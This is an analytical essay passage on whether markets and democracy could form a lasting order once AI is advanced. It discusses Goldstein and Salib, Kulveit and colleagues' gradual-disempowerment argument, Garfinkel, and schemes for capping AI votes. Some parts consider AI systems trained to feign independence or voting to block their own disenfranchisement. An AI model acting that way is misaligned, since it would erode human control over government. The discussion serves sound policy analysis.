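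In one of the early interviews that MichaelA collected, MacAskill said it would be reckless to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He would have them supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, while people made the judgements. Machines might gradually take over more of the decisions, possibly over a very long time.

This arrangement keeps people in charge but loses much of the speed. Even if an AI system produced a new moral theory in an hour, people might need decades to understand it, argue about it and see how it worked in practice. If it failed to convince them, the theory might be wrong or they might be unable to follow it, and Wei Dai's objection suggests they would have no agreed way to tell which.

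People might keep up by improving their own minds. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, allowed for "improved cognitive ability" when it described the long reflection. But Ord lists genetic improvement among the steps that should wait until the reflection is over. Humanity might therefore have to become partly posthuman to decide whether to become posthuman. This would be less of a problem with reversible aids, such as AI advisers that people can switch off, than with changes that children inherit.

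Another way to save time is to stop seeking agreement. MacAskill once suggested dividing the universe equally among everyone alive and letting them trade. With 10 billion people and 20 billion reachable galaxies, each person would get two. Nobody would need to persuade the whole world, and no small group could hold everyone back. But MacAskill worried that if there is a correct answer about what is valuable, many owners might miss it. Somebody would also have to protect each person's galaxies from other owners.

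Goldstein and Salib ask what any of these schemes would add, since liberal societies have debated and revised their values for centuries. The long reflection adds a delay before acting. Liberal societies usually let people act while the debate continues and correct mistakes later, as they did with slavery, though after immense suffering. That method fails when nobody can undo the mistake, so the case for waiting is much stronger for a few irreversible steps than for growth or social change in general.

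## Markets and democracy as a permanent order

People who cannot agree on what society should become may still agree on how to make decisions. They could make the rules for trade, elections and individual rights permanent, and let everything else change. These rules might last for thousands of years, even if the people who wrote them could not predict what people would own, believe or look like by then.

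The American journalist Virginia Postrel defended a similar attitude to the future in *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998). She contrasted *stasis*, "a regulated, engineered world", with *dynamism*, "a world of constant creation, discovery, and competition" (quoted by AEI, a Washington think tank). By dynamism she meant open-ended change through decentralised trial, competition and correction. Kabaservice, in *The libertarian prophet of the abundance movement with Virginia Postrel*, credits her with seeing as early as 1990 that this division was becoming more important in American politics than the one between left and right.

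Toner (2025), in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, applies the contrast to AI. Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks it explains much of the conflict over AI safety in 2023 and 2024 and offers a clearer way to criticise some safety proposals. For example, a law that let only three laboratories build advanced AI would reduce the number of places where an accident could start, but it would also leave fewer people able to discover a mistake all three had made.

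Dynamism alone does not ensure that a managed future avoids both stagnation and a post-human transition, because the competition behind it might replace people with something else. Defenders of markets and democracy as a permanent order have to show that fixed procedures can direct competition for a very long time without eventually being destroyed by it.

### Testing the usual arguments

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib try to show that markets and democracy could serve as a permanent order. They ask whether the assumptions behind the standard arguments for each would still hold with advanced AI, space settlement and extremely rapid growth. They compare institutions and do not try to say what the best future would contain. Forethought's interview with Goldstein and Salib describes their position as a "null hypothesis" that today's liberal institutions may already hold most of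 the answers.

Goldstein and Salib's first argument for markets, taken from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that they draw on information dispersed among many people. A commuter, for example, may not know how much she would pay for a quieter train until someone offers her a ticket. Soviet planners could not collect such knowledge. An AI planner could process far more data than they did, but Goldstein and Salib distinguish processing information from drawing it out of people, and argue that some of it exists only when people see prices and choose. This is persuasive for new products, but less so for routine purchases, which a machine that knew the commuter well might predict better than she could.

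Goldstein and Salib add that even a perfect planner could not make anyone in a perfectly working market better off without making someone else worse off, a condition economists call *Pareto efficiency*. But a world in which one person owns everything can also be Pareto efficient. They rely on taxes and transfers to prevent that, so their case for markets depends on a government that still cares about ordinary people.

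Markets also reward innovation, since firms that find better methods take business from firms that don't. If good ideas ran out, markets would lose this advantage but could still allocate goods, and the order would stagnate without necessarily decaying. Goldstein and Salib think good ideas might never run out, and cite Michael Nielsen's suggestion that discovering a field's basic laws can begin an explosion of invention. Computer science, for instance, produced most of its useful results after mathematicians had defined what a computation is.

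Market concentration is a more serious threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that whoever reaches space resources first will keep them. Goldstein and Salib reply that Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Owners sell to people who can make better use of a resource, and an owner who hoards it encourages others to invent substitutes. A democratic government can also break up a monopoly, as the United States did with Standard Oil. Goldstein and Salib therefore prefer medium-sized private claims in space, even on a first-come basis, to common ownership or equal shares.

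The comparison leaves out the balance of power. The American government was much stronger than Standard Oil, whereas a company that controlled most of the solar system's energy might be stronger than any government. Trade would not help much if the owner wanted territory for its own sake.

Goldstein and Salib do have a good answer to the related claim that two owners who each want as much of the universe as possible would have nothing to trade. One could specialise in spacecraft engines and the other in computing, and trading would let both start expanding sooner. Both would gain from this because more galaxies move out of reach every year.

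### Why democracy might matter more in the future

Goldstein and Salib's results for democracy are more mixed. One classic argument for democracy is that voters are collectively wiser than any one of them. If 101 people each have a 55% chance of picking the better of two policies, and they judge independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time. But if technology made each person 99% accurate, voting could improve accuracy by at most one percentage point. Goldstein and Salib accept that this argument may weaken.

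They think the public goods argument for democracy will hold. It comes from *selectorate theory*, which explains leaders' behavior by how many supporters they need to stay in office. For example, a ruler with $1 billion could either give cash to supporters or build a water system worth $5,000 to each of a million residents. A dictator who depends on 1,000 people can give each of them $1 million, so he has little reason to build the water system. A president who needs 500,001 votes could give each supporter just under $2,000, so building the water system is a better way to win.

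Democracy also makes promises of redistribution more credible. In a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, a rich elite that fears a revolt can promise to tax itself and share the money. The poor may revolt anyway, because they know the elite may break this promise once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise more believable, because taking the vote away would require a coup or wide consent.

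If revolt became impossible, fear of it would no longer give the elite a reason to share. Goldstein and Salib think the danger of revolt might increase instead, because future technology could make powerful weapons cheap enough for ordinary citizens. That would be a risky basis for a permanent order, since weapons that scare rulers into treating citizens fairly could also destroy the society.

They expect the argument from error correction to grow stronger. Voters don't have to know which policy is best, as long as they can tell that things are going badly and remove the government without bloodshed. The less anyone can foresee, the more valuable this is. Democracies can also revise their own procedures, for instance by changing the voting system. However, elections correct only the mistakes that voters notice in time and still have the power to reverse.

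Goldstein and Salib compare today's pessimists with Karl Marx, who saw real problems in early industrial society and wrongly concluded that they would lead to crisis. Wages rose, and democratic governments built welfare states. But factories needed workers throughout this period. If wages and political rights grew mainly because employers and governments needed people, the example is weak evidence about an economy that does not need them.

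### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops this concern into a general argument. It notes that consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and that workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. People influence the economy deliberately when they strike or boycott a company. They also influence it without trying, because firms need them as workers and customers.

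Governments similarly depend on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers and police. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence has done much to keep states roughly aligned with human interests, and that it would fade if AI systems did the work.

People could hand control to AI systems without any machine rebelling. A company might let an AI system choose its suppliers because its competitors had cut costs that way. A ministry might let one draft regulations because a rival country was moving faster. Each decision could be sensible, and those who refused would lose ground, much as foragers did to farmers.

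Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people are comfortable but direct a shrinking part of the economy. If total income grew a hundredfold and people received 5% of it, they would be five times richer but control only 5% of spending. In *absolute disempowerment*, people cannot secure basic needs, perhaps because machines outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment might never produce the kind of crisis that makes voters remove a government.

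Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one institution would reliably correct another's failures. A state could tax AI companies and support everyone who had lost a job, but citizens would then depend on the state for their income just as the state stopped depending on them. Firms that profited from automation could use the money to influence both voters and laws. The paper suggests mandatory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and AI delegates that represent individual people. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more burdensome a rule is, the more companies and countries gain by evading it.

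*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. That assumption is questionable, because millions of people who lost their incomes might demand a halt to AI development long before they lost their influence. But a halt in one country would not stop development in others, and people who remained comfortable might not demand one.

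Goldstein and Salib question whether human labour would lose its value. Suppose an AI system's time is worth $1,000 an hour in research, and it needs six minutes for a job that takes a person an hour. Using the AI for that job costs $100 in lost research, so an employer might pay a person almost that much. In this case, human wages rise as AI time becomes more valuable. But if copies became so plentiful that an hour of AI time was worth only $1, an employer would pay a person no more than ten cents for the same job. Wages could also fall below subsistence if AI systems needed the same scarce land or energy as people.

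### Whether democracy is a fad

Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, reached a similar conclusion from political history. States were mostly dictatorships for about five thousand years, and democracy became common only in the last two hundred. Greek democracy also lasted a couple of centuries before it disappeared. Other trends, including the spread of Christianity and Islam, have survived much longer, so the historical record alone is not enough to predict whether democracy will last.

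His main argument is about why elites accepted democracy. In farming societies, landowners had good reason to fear that poor voters would divide up their estates. Factories were harder to divide, and their owners benefited from schools that trained their workers. Industrial workers also lived close together in cities, where they could organise, and governments needed them for mass armies. Automation could reverse all of this. Owners would gain nothing from educating the public, strikes would have no effect, and machines could put down a revolt.

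Garfinkel suggested about an 80% chance that a much smaller share of people would live under democracy in a thousand years, but later said nobody should take the number too seriously. One reader replied that Garfinkel had no systematic count of how often two-century-old trends reverse. Without one, the Greek example shows only that such trends can reverse.

von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews research on these causes. Many European countries granted universal suffrage around the time of major wars, which fits the idea that rulers traded votes for soldiers. The evidence that armed citizens keep governments democratic is much weaker, since countries with many privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic. This also weakens Goldstein and Salib's hope that cheap weapons would keep elites honest.

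Democracies may also survive because they perform well. Von Knebel cites a finding that income per head rises by about 20% after a country becomes democratic. If democracies remained richer and better at correcting mistakes after automation, competition might favour them even though they no longer needed their citizens' labour. But studies disagree about whether democracies are more innovative, and AI might help dictators get accurate information, which they have traditionally struggled to do.

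The record of established democracies is more encouraging than Garfinkel's long view. *Why Democracies Survive* examines the years 1920 to 2019 and finds that democracies are sturdier than they look. Economic development protects them, and competition between parties has a momentum that even determined demagogues struggle to stop. In *Is democracy in danger?*, Treisman (2021) used historical data to estimate that the risk of democratic breakdown in the United States was extremely low.

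These findings suggest that a democracy can outlive some of the conditions that created it, but every country in the data still needed human workers. If national wealth protects democracy because rich economies depend on educated citizens, that protection would not extend to an economy that ran without them. It might persist if wealth protects democracy because comfortable people have little reason to support a coup.

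### Oil states and taxes on AI

Kulveit's and Goldstein's groups disagree most sharply over *rentier states*, which are funded mainly by income from a resource such as oil instead of taxes on their citizens' work. A government with oil money can buy the loyalty of soldiers and powerful families without asking the public for much. Kulveit and colleagues expect states funded by taxes on AI profits to become similarly unresponsive to their citizens.

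Goldstein and Salib reply that this misapplies the theory. The economist Hazem Beblawi, whose work it draws on, required that the income come from abroad and that only a few people help produce it. He wrote that even a substantial internal rent "is not sufficient". A Gulf government owns its oil, but private citizens could own AI systems, and the government would depend on them for part of the profits. If the owners shut down their machines or refused to pay, the state would lose revenue, as it does now when workers strike.

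This is a real difference, but it makes the state depend on owners, who may be few. Suppose AI earns 95% of national income, 1% of citizens own all of it, and the government taxes all income at the same rate. If the other 99% stopped work, the government would lose only 5% of its revenue. If everyone owned an equal share, the 99% could withhold almost all of its revenue. Goldstein and Salib note that redistribution would help people buy shares in AI, so ownership might spread. But voters would first have to obtain generous redistribution.

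Owners' threat to stop production is also weaker than workers'. A striking engineer keeps her skills, but a government might seize a data centre and have other machines run it. Goldstein and Salib say that a democratic majority could easily expropriate a single company that owned all the AI, which they count as protection for voters. But if seizure is that easy, the company's threat to stop production would do little to restrain a government that no longer answers to voters.

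The mobility of wealth creates a similar problem. Von Knebel reports the argument that rich people fear democracy less when they can move their wealth away from high taxes, and that oil states remain authoritarian partly because their wealth cannot be moved. AI software can be moved abroad in seconds, but data centres can't. Owners would be hard to tax if they could move their wealth, and would have more reason to oppose democracy if they couldn't.

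Goldstein and Salib cite Norway as an example of a responsive government with resource wealth, which needs both voters' consent and private companies' help to extract its oil. But Norway was already a democracy when it found the oil, and its government still taxes wages and employs people. Its example shows that resource wealth need not ruin a working democracy, but not how a democracy would fare if hardly anyone's work mattered.

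Taxing AI owners could therefore keep people fed, and redistribution could keep them important as customers. Goldstein and Salib are right that this differs from living on oil exports. But the taxes would not keep a government dependent on most citizens unless ownership was broad and owners could withhold something it needed. Otherwise elections and courts would have to hold the government accountable on their own. They might succeed for generations, particularly if voters set up the system while their labour was still valuable. Over thousands of years, though, the order would have to last without the government's dependence on its citizens, which used to help repair it after a failure.

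### Voters that anyone can copy

Goldstein and Salib think markets could absorb AI systems fairly easily. If a machine serves its owner, the law can punish the owner for what the machine does. If it has goals of its own, they would give it legal rights and duties so that it has something to lose. Absorbing AI systems into elections is harder. A person takes about 18 years to become a voter and may disagree with her parents, while a programmer can quickly copy an AI system and choose its opinions.

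Suppose 100 million people vote and a candidate is losing by 52% to 48%. If every AI system has a vote, slightly more than 4 million copies of an AI loyal to that candidate would reverse the result. At $1,000 a year in computing costs per copy, they would cost about $4 billion for a full year, or about $11 million if they had to run only on election day. Any rival could do the same, so whoever could afford the most computing power would win.

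This would also undo the other benefits of democracy. A president who owed his victory to the owner of a few data centres would not need to build a water system for everyone. Poor people could not trust a promise of redistribution if the rich could outvote them the next year.

One remedy is to deny the vote to machines that obey their owners, since the owners already vote. Somebody would then have to distinguish a loyal machine from an independent mind that happened to agree with its maker. Owners would have a strong incentive to train their machines to appear independent.

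Another option is to limit how fast AI systems can reproduce. If 1 million of them doubled in number every week, they would outnumber 100 million people in less than seven weeks. If their growth were limited to 2% a year and the human population stayed constant, this would take about 233 years. The limit would give a society time to adapt, but AI systems would still eventually outnumber people, and a country that kept to the limit might fall behind one that did not.

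Goldstein and Salib also suggest requiring random variation in the opinions of new AI systems. If 4 million copies each had an even chance of supporting either side, the expected advantage would be zero, and the actual margin would usually be at most a few thousand votes. An owner could no longer buy a large majority this way. But regulators would have to decide which opinions to vary and over what range, and that decision could tilt every later election.

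A cap on the total weight of AI votes is simpler. It leaves the auction in place but limits how much voting power a winner can gain. The table covers the case where all AI systems vote together, as they might if one company had paid for most of them. It also shows how many people would have to agree to abolish the AI vote if a constitutional amendment needed two-thirds of all votes and every AI system opposed it.

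| AI systems' share of all votes | Human support a candidate needs if every AI votes for her | Human support needed to abolish the AI vote |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47% | 70% |
| 10% | 44% | 74% |
| 20% | 37.5% | 83% |
| 30% | 29% | 95% |
| 40% | 17% | impossible |

Even a 20% cap would let a candidate win with well under half of the human vote. A very low cap would protect people better, but it would be deeply unfair if billions of AI systems turned out to be conscious. Goldstein and Salib say the best rule depends partly on whether AI systems have wellbeing that matters morally, which nobody knows yet.

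### Whether entrenchment is lock-in

Goldstein and Salib expect that many of these rules would have to go into constitutions, where ordinary majorities could not change them. They cite the US Senate and the Bill of Rights as existing protections against majority rule. The Senate also shows how durable such a bargain can be, since the Constitution gives every state two senators regardless of population, and no amendment can take away a state's equal vote without its consent.

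Entrenching a voting rule is a form of lock-in, but it locks in much less than entrenching a religion or a ruler. People could still change their jobs, beliefs, laws and leaders, and with a suitable amendment procedure they could change the voting rule itself. Some of the proposed rules would lock in more. A requirement to install "basic liberal values" in every new AI voter would settle part of the outcome in advance, because those voters would be designed under the order they are supposed to judge.

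An amendment giving AI systems a vote could also be harder to reverse than to pass. Once they had a substantial vote, they could help to block its removal, as the last column of the table shows. Until then, people could give them a vote at any time, and over thousands of years one generation might well do so. A ban on such amendments would prevent this, but it would also permanently exclude any AI systems that deserved a vote. The founders could not make the rule reliable and also let later generations correct it.

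The procedures would also need protection from outside. Goldstein and Salib imagine self-governing planets under a loose hierarchy of federations, with fewer rules at each higher level, so that planets can experiment and a failure on one need not spread. But if the top level could not enforce limits on copying or voting, planets that ignored those limits might outgrow the rest. If it could enforce them everywhere and indefinitely, it would have much of the power of Bostrom's singleton, and its own constitution would have to last as long as the order did. Goldstein and Salib see the separation of powers and regular elections as safeguards against any dominant institution, and these would have to restrain the top level too.

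Even if markets and democracy lasted, they would not keep civilisation human. The civilisation Goldstein and Salib describe includes biological people, AI systems and many kinds of being in between, all trading and voting. They also expect an economic incentive to enhance people's minds if ordinary humans become too slow for machines to work with. Bostrom's mindless economy could arise through the same kind of voluntary exchange. A legislature could tax or forbid such exchanges, but by then its members might include, or depend on, those who profited from them.

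Someone who values fair procedures could accept all of these changes, as long as each new kind of citizen had rights and bad governments still lost elections. Keeping human beings in charge would require at least a permanent cap on the AI vote, and probably limits on how much of the economy and government machines could run. Such limits would reduce the growth and openness that make dynamism attractive. If AI systems did deserve equal treatment, human rule would depend on permanently denying it to them.
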